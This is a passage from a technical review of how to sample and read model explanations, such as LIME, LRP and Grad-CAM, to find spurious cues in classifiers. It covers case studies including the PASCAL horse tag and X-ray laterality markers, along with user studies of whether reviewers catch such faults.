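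Veterinary authorities face the same problem when they want to show that a country's cattle are free of an infection without testing every cow. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, describe the usual solution, which is to assume that the infection is present at some low level, called the design prevalence, and calculate how likely the sample would then be to contain no positive test. *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures*, on foot-and-mouth disease, uses the formula above, with a p that already includes the chance that the laboratory test detects an infected animal. Just as the authorities choose the design prevalence, reviewers deciding on deployment choose p, and they should base it on the harm a cue could do. In a system that makes 10,000 decisions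 a day, a cue that drives 1% of them affects 100 people or photographs daily.

The 95% is only a convention. Meletis and colleagues describe an alternative that minimises the cost of reading explanations plus the expected cost of a miss. Suppose a deployer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model relies on some cue in 5% of its decisions, and that deploying it with that cue would cost as much as reading 10,000 explanations. After reading n explanations without finding the cue, the deployer should read another as long as 0.2 × 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ is greater than 1, so the best number to read is 90.

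### Why reviewers miss rare cues

Reviewers probably miss a cue more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A deployer who tests reviewers on a practice set where half the maps show a cue could therefore overestimate s. With s = 0.93 from the practice set, the deployer would plan for 321 explanations to find a 1% cue. If s then fell to 0.70 in the real review, the chance of missing the cue would be 10% instead of 5%.

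*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change significantly. The shift was larger when people were told after every image whether they were right. Reviewers of explanations don't get that feedback, so the effect may be weaker in a deployment review, and the paper also found signs that small studies exaggerate it. However, people in these experiments knew what they were looking for, which reviewers usually don't. Since the problem seems to be more a reluctance to report targets than an inability to recognize them, it makes sense to ask reviewers to flag anything doubtful. An intervention test can identify the false alarms later.

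The formula also assumes that each failure to notice is independent of the others. Suppose instead that half of all reviewers would never recognise a certain scanner mark as suspicious and the other half always would. A single reviewer then has about a 50% chance of missing it, whether they review 119 explanations or 1,000. Adding a second, independently chosen reviewer would reduce the chance that both miss it to about 25%, so at some point adding reviewers helps more than adding explanations.

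### SP-LIME

Random selection often shows the reviewer the same cue many times. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME (submodular pick LIME) to avoid this. It chooses as many explanations as a person is willing to read, and picks them so that together they show as many important features as possible. For text, the features are words.

1. LIME explains every decision in the pool.
2. The results form a matrix W with one row per decision and one column per feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute value of feature j's coefficient in explanation i, or 0 if the explanation does not contain that feature.
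3. Each feature gets an importance, which is the square root of its column sum: Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ).
4. The coverage of a set V of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them: c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ × 1[Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V]. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, so a feature counts once however many explanations show it.
5. Starting with no explanations, the algorithm adds whichever one raises c(V) most, and repeats this until it has B.

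Coverage in this sense is a total of feature importance, and it can be high even if the chosen explanations resemble few of the model's other decisions.

For example, a classifier might rely on four words to classify four newsgroup posts. "God" and "church" are legitimate evidence. "Posting" comes from the message header, and the fourth word is the name of someone who posted often. Ribeiro and colleagues found that their classifier also used such names after they removed the headers. All coefficients in this example are 0 or 1.

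| | God | church | Posting | poster's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Post 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Post 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Post 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Importance | √3 = 1.73 | √3 = 1.73 | 1 | 1 |

With a budget of two, the algorithm first picks post 1, because posts 1 and 4 each have a coverage of 3.46 and posts 2 and 3 each have 2.73. Post 4 would add nothing, because it contains the same words as post 1, while post 2 or post 3 would add 1. The algorithm therefore picks post 2 and finishes with a coverage of 4.46. The reviewer sees "Posting" but not the poster's name. Posts 2 and 3 together would have shown all four words, for a coverage of 5.46. Even so, the algorithm is sure to show one of the two spurious words, whereas two posts drawn at random have a one-in-six chance of showing neither.

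There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 explanations from 1,000, which is far too many to compare, so the algorithm doesn't search for the best set directly. Its result is still guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible coverage. This is because coverage is submodular, which means that an explanation never adds more to a large set than it would have added to a smaller set inside it. At any stage, adding all B explanations of the best set would close the whole gap between the current coverage and the best possible, so at least one of them would close at least 1/B of the gap by itself. The algorithm does at least as well at every step, so after B steps at most (1 − 1/B)ᴮ of the original gap remains, which is always below 1/e. For B = 2, the same argument guarantees 75%, and the example reached 82%.

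### The test with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether SP-LIME helps in choosing between two models, first with simulated users and later with people. They added ten artificial features to reviews of books and DVDs that a classifier had to label positive or negative. In the training and validation data, each artificial feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data it appeared in 10% of both, so it no longer carried any information about the class. They then trained classifiers until they had pairs whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points, so that nobody could identify the better classifier from validation accuracy.

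The simulated user read B explanations for each classifier and marked every artificial feature that appeared in them as untrustworthy. The program then counted the validation predictions that depended on marked features, and the user chose the classifier with fewer of them. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick identified the better classifier more often than any other combination. Its advantage over LIME with random selection was largest when the user saw only a few explanations.

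This is good evidence that avoiding repetition helps when a reviewer can examine only a few decisions. However, the simulated user had an easier job than a real reviewer because it recognised every artificial feature it saw. The features were also common enough that, if the classes were the same size, each would appear in about 15% of the training reviews. The test therefore does not show how well SP-LIME works for a cue that appears in 1%.

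### Why SP-LIME can miss rare cues

The algorithm probably performs poorly on rare cues. In a pool of 100 explanations with coefficients of 0 or 1, a feature that appears in all 100 has an importance of √100 = 10, and a feature that appears in only one has an importance of 1. The square root reduces the ratio from 100 to 1 to 10 to 1, but the algorithm will still choose an explanation that adds a common feature over one that adds only the rare cue, and the budget may run out before it selects the rare cue.

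Real coefficients can make this worse. A word with a coefficient of 0.05 in all 100 explanations has an importance of √5 ≈ 2.24, while a word with a coefficient of 0.90 in only one explanation has an importance of √0.90 ≈ 0.95, even though it practically decided that case. A deployer who worries about rare cues could give every feature the same importance, but the algorithm would then tend to select explanations full of unusual words, most of them harmless. Clustering the explanations is another way to find rare strategies.

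SP-LIME also saves only reading time. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), it needs a LIME explanation of every candidate before it can choose any, which takes a lot of computation. If explaining the whole pool takes too much, the deployer has to run the algorithm on a random sample of n candidates, and the chance that the sample contains no example of the cue is again (1 − p)ⁿ.

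### Selection for images

A column of W has to represent the same feature in every row. This holds for text, since "Posting" is the same word in every post, but not for images. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) explains that LIME divides each image into regions separately. Region 7 may be snow in one photograph and an ear in the next, so adding up the coefficients of "region 7" is meaningless.

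Ribeiro and colleagues left this problem for future work, suggesting that each region be described by something comparable across images, such as its colour histogram. Colour would put most patches of snow in the same column, but it might also put white fur and overcast sky there. The reviewer could then see a white wolf from that column and never see the snow. People could instead name the regions by hand, but they would have to look at every image, which the method was supposed to spare them.

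A deployer can also select explanations without matching regions. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) uses integer programming, an exact optimisation technique, to choose explanations so that as many data points as possible lie within a set distance of at least one of them. Each chosen explanation must also meet a minimum fidelity. On two healthcare datasets, this method reached more data points than submodular pick at every budget. This is not surprising, because submodular pick doesn't try to maximise that number, but it confirms that a set of explanations can show many features and still represent few decisions. Neither dataset consisted of photographs, which would require a measure of distance that puts similar scenes close together. Comparing photographs pixel by pixel would not do that.

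### Errors and confidence

Many reviewers would start with the model's mistakes, which works well if the held-out data contain cases where the cue points to the wrong label. In the invented collection of wolves and huskies, the snow rule misclassifies every husky in snow, so a reviewer who reads the maps for those photographs should quickly notice the snow.

If there are no such cases, a reviewer can learn nothing from the mistakes. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, argue that collections outside the standard research benchmarks rarely contain them. They studied a large image model after training it further on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50 validation photographs per class. They compared the model's weights for each class with words from image captions and found that it associated firemen with the class "fire truck". They then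 generated 1,000 images of a peafowl, and the model recognised the bird in all of them. In 1,000 images of a peafowl with firemen but no fire truck, it recognised the bird in 5.3% and answered "fire truck" in 93.4%. A reviewer reading validation errors would find this problem only if the validation set included a photograph of a peafowl next to a fireman. The images are artificial and the combination is unusual, but a deployed system will also encounter unusual combinations.

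Sampling the decisions the model is least sure of has a similar weakness. A spurious cue can make a model confidently wrong, and a reviewer who reads only low-confidence decisions would miss those mistakes. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of a model that calls a white dog a cat with high confidence because of biases in its training data. According to *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018), such mistakes are especially harmful because a sensible user takes few precautions against them. Low-confidence decisions can still be useful to explain, because a model that weighs both the animal and the background may be unsure when they disagree.

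Random selection is not much better at finding confident mistakes, because they are rare. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) therefore searched for predictions where the classifier was likely to be overconfident, and found errors at a higher rate than the stated confidence implied (*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*). Reviewers can make the same comparison on any labelled sample. Among 200 decisions with a stated confidence of 98%, about 4 should be wrong. If 15 are wrong, the reviewer should read the explanations of all 15. Like all selection by error, this requires correct labels and cannot find a cue that has so far always led to the right answer.

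### Subgroups and collection sites

In stratified selection, the deployer divides the pool into groups and draws some decisions at random from each. The groups may be based on the kind of input, such as age group or animal species, or on the hospital or camera that supplied the image. The source matters because many spurious cues, such as the photographer's signature in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, enter when the images are collected and may come from a single source.

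Suppose 20 hospitals supplied a pool of X-rays, and the reviewer can read 100 explanations. One small hospital supplied 2% of the images, and the tag printed on them drives half of the system's decisions about them, or 1% of all decisions. If the reviewer picks 100 explanations at random, the chance of missing the tag is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Picking five from each hospital reduces that chance to 0.5⁵, or 3%.

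The same plan does badly if the cue appears in images from a large hospital. Suppose one hospital supplied 60% of the images, and a scanner mark drives 5% of the decisions on them, or 3% of all decisions. Random selection would miss the mark 5% of the time, but selecting five explanations from that hospital would miss it 77% of the time. If the mark were equally common at every hospital, the two plans would do equally well. Stratified selection therefore helps most with cues that are common within a small group.

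Meletis and colleagues recommend concentrating on the groups where an infection is most likely to be found if it is present. A deployer could likewise read more explanations from a hospital that prints text on its images, or from a camera that photographs only one species. This depends on someone having recorded the right groups. In the waterbird experiment of Sagawa and colleagues, the revealing groups were combinations of bird and background, which a reviewer can sample only if the background is recorded. Sampling by site also misses cues that appear only at sites outside the pool.

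With hundreds of cameras, the reviewer can't read explanations from every one. Reading many explanations from a few cameras is less informative than reading the same number from more cameras, because pictures from one camera resemble each other, as cows in one herd do. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) corrects for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect, D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of units from each cluster (here, a camera) and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between units in the same cluster. If ρ is 0.2 and the reviewer reads 20 explanations per camera, D is 4.8, and the 59 explanations needed for a 5% cue become 284, from 15 cameras. With five per camera, D is 1.8, and 107 explanations from 22 cameras are enough. For a watermark that one camera stamps on every picture, ρ is close to 1, so further explanations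 from that camera add almost nothing.

Each way of selecting decisions has different gaps, so it makes sense to combine them. A reviewer who can read 250 explanations from the 20 hospitals might take 120 at random, another 100 by choosing five from each hospital, and 30 from confident mistakes. The 120 random explanations give at least a 95% chance of finding a cue that drives 5% of decisions, even if the reviewer notices it only half the time. The other 130 can only improve that chance, but calculating by how much requires assuming where the cue occurs.

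## Spurious cues that explanations have revealed

The best-known spurious cue that explanations have revealed is a small text tag on photographs of horses in PASCAL VOC 2007. This public collection has 9,963 images labeled with 20 classes, such as horse, car and boat. Researchers had used the collection as a standard test for almost a decade before anyone reported the tag.

### The horse tag

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two systems on this collection. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of system that summarises the local patterns in an image as a long list of numbers and gives each number a learned weight. The other was a neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL photographs.

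The two systems recognized horses almost equally well. The older one, the Fisher vector classifier, had an average precision of 80.45%, and the network had 81.60%. Average precision measures how consistently a classifier ranks images that contain the object above images that don't. Across all 20 classes, the Fisher vector classifier averaged 59.99% and the network 72.12%, so horses seemed to be one of the older system's strengths.

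The researchers then used LRP to make attribution maps. The network's maps were bright on the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map was bright in the bottom left corner, where a closer look at the photograph showed a tag naming its source. Lapuschkin and colleagues found similar tags on about 20% of the horse photographs.

Editing images confirmed the suspicion that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Removing the tag from a horse photograph stopped the classifier from recognising the horse but hardly changed the network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Removing a tag could lower the output because the edit damaged the image, but that would not explain why adding one to a car picture produces the answer "horse". These edits show that the tag can decide a prediction, although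 a few edited images can't establish how often it does.

The tag was only part of the problem. About 80% of the horse photographs had no tag, so the tag alone cannot account for an average precision of 80%. Many of the untagged photographs came from riding competitions, and the maps showed that the classifier also relied on the hurdles. If a developer only blurred the tags, the system might still miss a horse in a field.

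Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the network did better. The Fisher vector classifier divides an image into areas and keeps separate numbers for each, which makes it easy to learn a cue that always appears in the same corner. The network had already learned useful features for recognising horses from a more varied collection of images, which included zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses). Both reasons are plausible, but the systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to separate their effects. The network also used a spurious cue, the artificial padding at the borders of aeroplane photographs, which people had missed when they read its maps one by one.

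### Boats and water

The same maps showed that the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them. Where a boat blocked the view of the horizon, the boat itself often received negative relevance. In a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the classifier detected strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane", while the network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat. Yet their average precision for boats on the test images differed by only about six points, at 70.88% for the classifier and 77.20% for the network.

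Bach and colleagues measured this reliance on the surroundings with a ratio:

μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the object's box) / (average relevance per pixel inside it),

where the box is a rectangle that people had drawn around the object. If pixels outside the box average 0.03 and pixels inside it 0.02, μ is 1.5. The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the network, and its ratios for boats and aeroplanes were particularly high. The measure is cheap when the boxes already exist, but it has blind spots. A rectangle around a climbing aeroplane contains a lot of sky, and a tag printed across a horse would count as part of the horse.

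A developer could have guessed that a boat classifier might rely on water and tested it on boats in dry dock, but the horse tag was much harder to guess. Explanations are probably most useful for cues like the tag, which no one would think to test for.

### Pneumonia: a cue found by testing at another hospital

Testing at another hospital first exposed the problem in chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's hospital network for *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

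Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images, 91.5% of those with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 79.9% of those without it came from the NIH. A rule that uses no information about lungs and simply ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore has an AUC of (0.915 + 0.799) / 2 = 0.857. They measured 0.861 for this rule on the pooled test set.

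A network trained on the pooled images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images. The drop was statistically significant, although the Indiana figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. The network had a lower AUC in Indiana than the hospital rule had on the pooled test set.

Zech and colleagues then checked whether a network could use the hospital as a cue. They trained a second network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. They also built training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia, varying only how those cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network performed consistently in Indiana. When one hospital had about ten times the rate of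 the other, performance improved on the pooled test images but not in Indiana. This is strong evidence that networks use the difference in rates, because the researchers changed that difference deliberately.

Attribution maps had only a supporting role. The researchers made them for the network that identified the hospital, not the one that diagnosed pneumonia. The maps highlighted laterality markers, the letters staff place on an X-ray to distinguish left from right. But so many other regions contributed that the researchers had to subtract the average score before the markers stood out. A reviewer would have had trouble seeing this cue, since a hospital's equipment and image processing can affect the whole picture.

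Another possible cue is the view, which is whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained so that its output did not depend on the view. This classifier predicted pneumonia better on images from an outside hospital than an ordinary classifier did, which suggests that the ordinary one relied on the view or something connected with it.

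### COVID-19: a cue identified by explanations

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. To find out what such systems learn, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their 408 images of COVID-19 patients came from a public collection assembled from scientific publications and websites, while their 112,120 images without the disease came from the NIH. Every systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

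The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. To check whether the drop came from infected patients with no visible signs in their lungs, DeGrave and colleagues repeated the test, counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of the disease. The drop remained, and simpler models showed it too.

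Attribution maps then suggested what the networks relied on. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently highlighted laterality markers, whose style differed between the two sources, and arrows that appeared only in the COVID-19 images. They also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, probably because patients were positioned differently.

The researchers also trained image generators to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble those with it, and the reverse. The generators changed how opaque the lungs looked, which is a legitimate sign of the disease, but they also frequently added or removed markers and annotations. The networks reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class. Because a generator changes many things at once, this result cannot isolate the effect of the markers.

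DeGrave and colleagues tested whether laterality markers influenced networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays by swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and a marker typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so pasting something into an X-ray could not by itself explain the result. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds.

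These findings show that testing at other hospitals can miss spurious cues that hold in more than one place. If men make up a larger share of COVID-19 patients at both the old hospital and the new one, a network that detects sex from an X-ray can use it as a cue at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the view in images from outside sources, and that differences in patient positioning were similar in their two datasets. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease, since half of it disappeared on outside data and some of the rest may have come from cues that both datasets share. This conclusion assumes that spurious cues caused the whole drop. Their checks make this likely but can't rule out every other difference between the datasets.

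Without an intervention test, maps leave more doubt about whether a network relies on a cue. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* examined one network's correct positive predictions on images from hospitals in Leeds. Grad-CAM consistently highlighted relevant areas, mostly the lower lungs and the margins of the heart. A more detailed gradient method also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, which the paper describes only as possible shortcuts. A reviewer with only the Grad-CAM maps could have missed the wires and tubes.

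Similar concerns apply to other medical images. Winkler and colleagues studied how surgical skin markings were associated with a network's performance on close-up images of skin lesions. A hospital could test a system for this cue by photographing the same lesion before and after a doctor marks it. ICT&Health's *AI cancer prediction models may rely on visual shortcuts* (2026) describes a University of Warwick study of more than 8,000 patient samples. Many models predicted tumour characteristics from microscope images with high accuracy, but often relied on correlations rather than direct biological signals.

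### Models trained without labels

Many developers now start with a foundation model instead of training a recognition system from scratch. Another organisation has trained this model on a large collection of images, without labels for any particular task. The model turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation, and the developer trains a small classifier on those numbers. A spurious cue in the foundation model can affect every system built on it.

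Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested this with PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. They simulated the data shortage early in the pandemic by combining NIH images with a small public COVID-19 collection that contained both positive and negative cases. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its balanced accuracy on the COVID-19 collection was only 75.2%, and it gave a false alarm on 40% of that collection's negative images. The test set had only 25 of these negatives, so the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points. The false-alarm rate over all 70 negative test images was 14%, because the other 45 came from the NIH.

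To find the cue, the researchers explained why PubMedCLIP represents two images as similar. If Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the representation of image x, the similarity of images x and x′ is

y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) × Φₖ(x′).

Their method, BiLRP, uses LRP to divide each Φₖ among the regions of its image. For every pair of regions, one from each image, it then multiplies their shares and adds the products over all k to get a score.

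Suppose two X-rays have the representations (3, 1) and (2, 2), so their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. In the first X-ray, a text annotation contributes 2 of the 3, and the lungs contribute the remaining 1 and all of the second number. In the second X-ray, an annotation contributes all of the first number and the lungs contribute all of the second. The pair of annotations contributes 2 × 2 = 4, half of the total similarity.

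BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 images to text annotations in both images. The researchers did not need to know which collection an image came from or what task the classifier would perform, so a deployer could look for such a cue before building on the foundation model.

BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, traces the cue to CLIP in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*. PubMedCLIP is based on CLIP, a general-purpose model that learned by matching images with their captions. Text and faces help with that task, so it makes sense that CLIP gives them too much weight.

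Kauffmann and colleagues tested CLIP and two other models trained without labels, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, on photographs of trucks and fish. Using BiLRP, they found that CLIP treated two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner, and that all three models responded to people in fish photographs rather than to the fish. They then measured accuracy on images where these cues no longer helped. For trucks, they inserted a logo into every image. For fish, they kept only photographs with people and balanced the classes.

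| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and that of the other models by at most 0.6, so the loss is specific to CLIP. When the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, its accuracy on trucks with logos rose to 85.0%, which is further evidence that text caused the drop. The fish results are harder to interpret because the model trained with labels also lost 2.0 points, which suggests that the photographs with people were somewhat harder in general. Barlow Twins lost much more than that, at 7.5 points, but CLIP lost only slightly more,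 at 2.7.

The same problem occurs less visibly in industrial inspection. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple model that detects defects by comparing a product photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of sound products. Explanations showed that it responded to very fine background detail as well as to the defects. The researchers then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Image quality had improved, but the threshold for raising an alarm was still set for the old level of background noise.

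### CLIP and backgrounds

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) measured how much CLIP depends on the background of an image. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen, producing 33,000 images. One version of CLIP was on average 23.78 percentage points less accurate on these images than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but dropped by more than 50% for others. The editing model may have altered the objects slightly, so the new backgrounds may not account for the entire loss.

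The same researchers used explanations to classify CLIP's errors, and the result seems to contradict the large drop. Their method groups similar parts of an image, hides one group at a time, and records how much the match between the image and the class name weakens. They counted an error as background-driven if the important groups lay mostly in the background. This was true of only 9.1% of errors on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photographs in common and uncommon settings. Confusion between similar classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang, accounted for 46.6% of errors on ImageNet and 60.4% on CounterAnimals.

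The two findings can both be right. The error shares come from ordinary photographs, while the 23.78 points come from edited ones in which objects often appear in unlikely places. The shares also exclude correct answers that depend on the background, as when CLIP recognised a water ouzel (a river bird) by the water around it. They are likely to miss errors that CLIP makes because a familiar background is absent, since a map cannot show what is missing. The share of background-driven errors is therefore likely to understate how much CLIP relies on backgrounds.

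### Effects on deployment

The cases above document faults in research models. None shows an organisation withholding, withdrawing or retraining a working system because of an explanation. The horse classifier was a benchmark entry, and Zech and colleagues simulated a screening task. DeGrave and colleagues trained copies of published designs, so their results give reason to doubt the published systems but did not test them directly.

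Bach and colleagues recommend making attribution maps while collecting data and choosing a model. If a map reveals a spurious cue, they advise choosing another model or extending the data until the cue no longer helps. Switching models would have been easy for horses, because the neural network was available and slightly more accurate. DeGrave and colleagues go further and argue that explanations should be a prerequisite for using such systems in clinics. They also recommend collecting and processing training images in the same way as the images the system will receive in use.

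A deployer may have less choice when the cue comes from a foundation model. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that a known flaw can persist because retraining such a model is expensive and new versions are released only periodically. Developers can correct each classifier built on the model, but they have to repeat the work for every new task.

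## How well people judge models from individual explanations

The researchers who found the horse tag and the X-ray markers understood both the models and the explanation methods. A deployer can't learn from such discoveries how often reviewers look at a faulty model's maps and miss the fault. To measure that, researchers have to ask people to judge a model with a known fault, and these experiments have had conflicting results. In some, explanations helped people with no technical training pick out the worse of two models, while in others they did little even for people with experience in machine learning.

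### Wolves and huskies

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

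The researchers showed ten of the classifier's decisions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight decisions were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky in snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible feature.

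| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase in mentions of snow suggests that explanations can make a visible cue much easier to notice. But nearly half of the students had already thought of snow, since both mistakes pointed to it. Some of the others may have noticed it only because they looked at the photographs again. No group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of a second look.

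The drop in trust is harder to interpret because the students never judged a sound model. If explanations make people suspicious of every model, trust in a sound one would have fallen too. Suppose one in five models under review is faulty, and reviewers reject 89% of the faulty ones, the share of students who distrusted the wolf classifier at the end. If they also reject 5% of sound models, 82% of the models they reject are faulty, but that share falls to 43% if they reject 30% of sound models.

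In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues repeated the wolf and husky test with better controls. They measured whether people could predict the model's answers, rather than whether people trusted it. Each participant completed three rounds, each time studying five photographs with the model's answers and then predicting its answers for seven new ones. The model was wrong on half of the photographs, so a participant who always named the correct animal would predict the model's answer only half the time.

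Some participants saw attribution maps while studying the model's answers, and others saw no maps. A control group saw maps computed from the photograph alone, so these maps contained no information about the model. Nobody saw a map while predicting, because it might have revealed the answer. The analysis covered 242 people in eight groups. The table gives the share of the model's answers that five of these groups predicted correctly.

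| Shown with the model's answers | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| Plain gradient map | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| SmoothGrad map | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Grad-CAM map | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of an image, each with random noise added. SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and a method that covers one part of the image at a time were all significantly better than no map. Each person took part in only one group, so a second look at the same photographs cannot explain the difference. The unrelated maps did not help, so the mere presence of a coloured map cannot explain it either. This is fairly strong evidence that maps help people understand a model that relies on snow. The experiment does not show how often people would reject a sound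 model, because its only wolf classifier was biased.

### Choosing between two text classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked people to choose between the two newsgroup classifiers described earlier. The classifier with the higher test accuracy did worse on web pages.

The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each participant read six posts, with up to six important words marked for each classifier, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The researchers tested two explanation methods and two ways of choosing the posts, with 100 people for each combination. Participants were good at identifying the better classifier in all four combinations, and they did best with LIME explanations of posts chosen by submodular pick. *Are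 Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) gives the success rate as 90%.

This experiment also had no group without explanations. But Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup collection and did not notice the serious problems in the data. That makes it more likely that the explanations led to the good result.

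The task was also easier than a deployment review in two ways. The participants knew that one classifier was better, so they only had to compare the two, not decide whether either was good enough. They could also judge each cue by itself, because anyone who reads English knows that "Posting" is not evidence of atheism. A bright patch on a photograph rarely has such an obvious meaning. In a related experiment, crowd workers marked words that a classifier should not use, and they largely agreed. Of about 200 words marked on average, at least half of the workers chose 174, and all of them chose 68.

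### Rating one image model for deployment

A deployer usually has a single model to judge and doesn't know what might be wrong with it. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested 200 people in a similar position. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers were sound and others relied on a spurious cue, which the researchers had confirmed with an intervention test.

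Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of influential training images, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a named concept. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The researchers told some participants that there might be spurious cues but did not tell the others. About half of the participants had trained a model before, and 52 of the 200 had no familiarity with machine learning. The table gives the participants' median ratings.

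| Explanation | Sound model, no hint | Faulty model, no hint | Sound model, hint | Faulty model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
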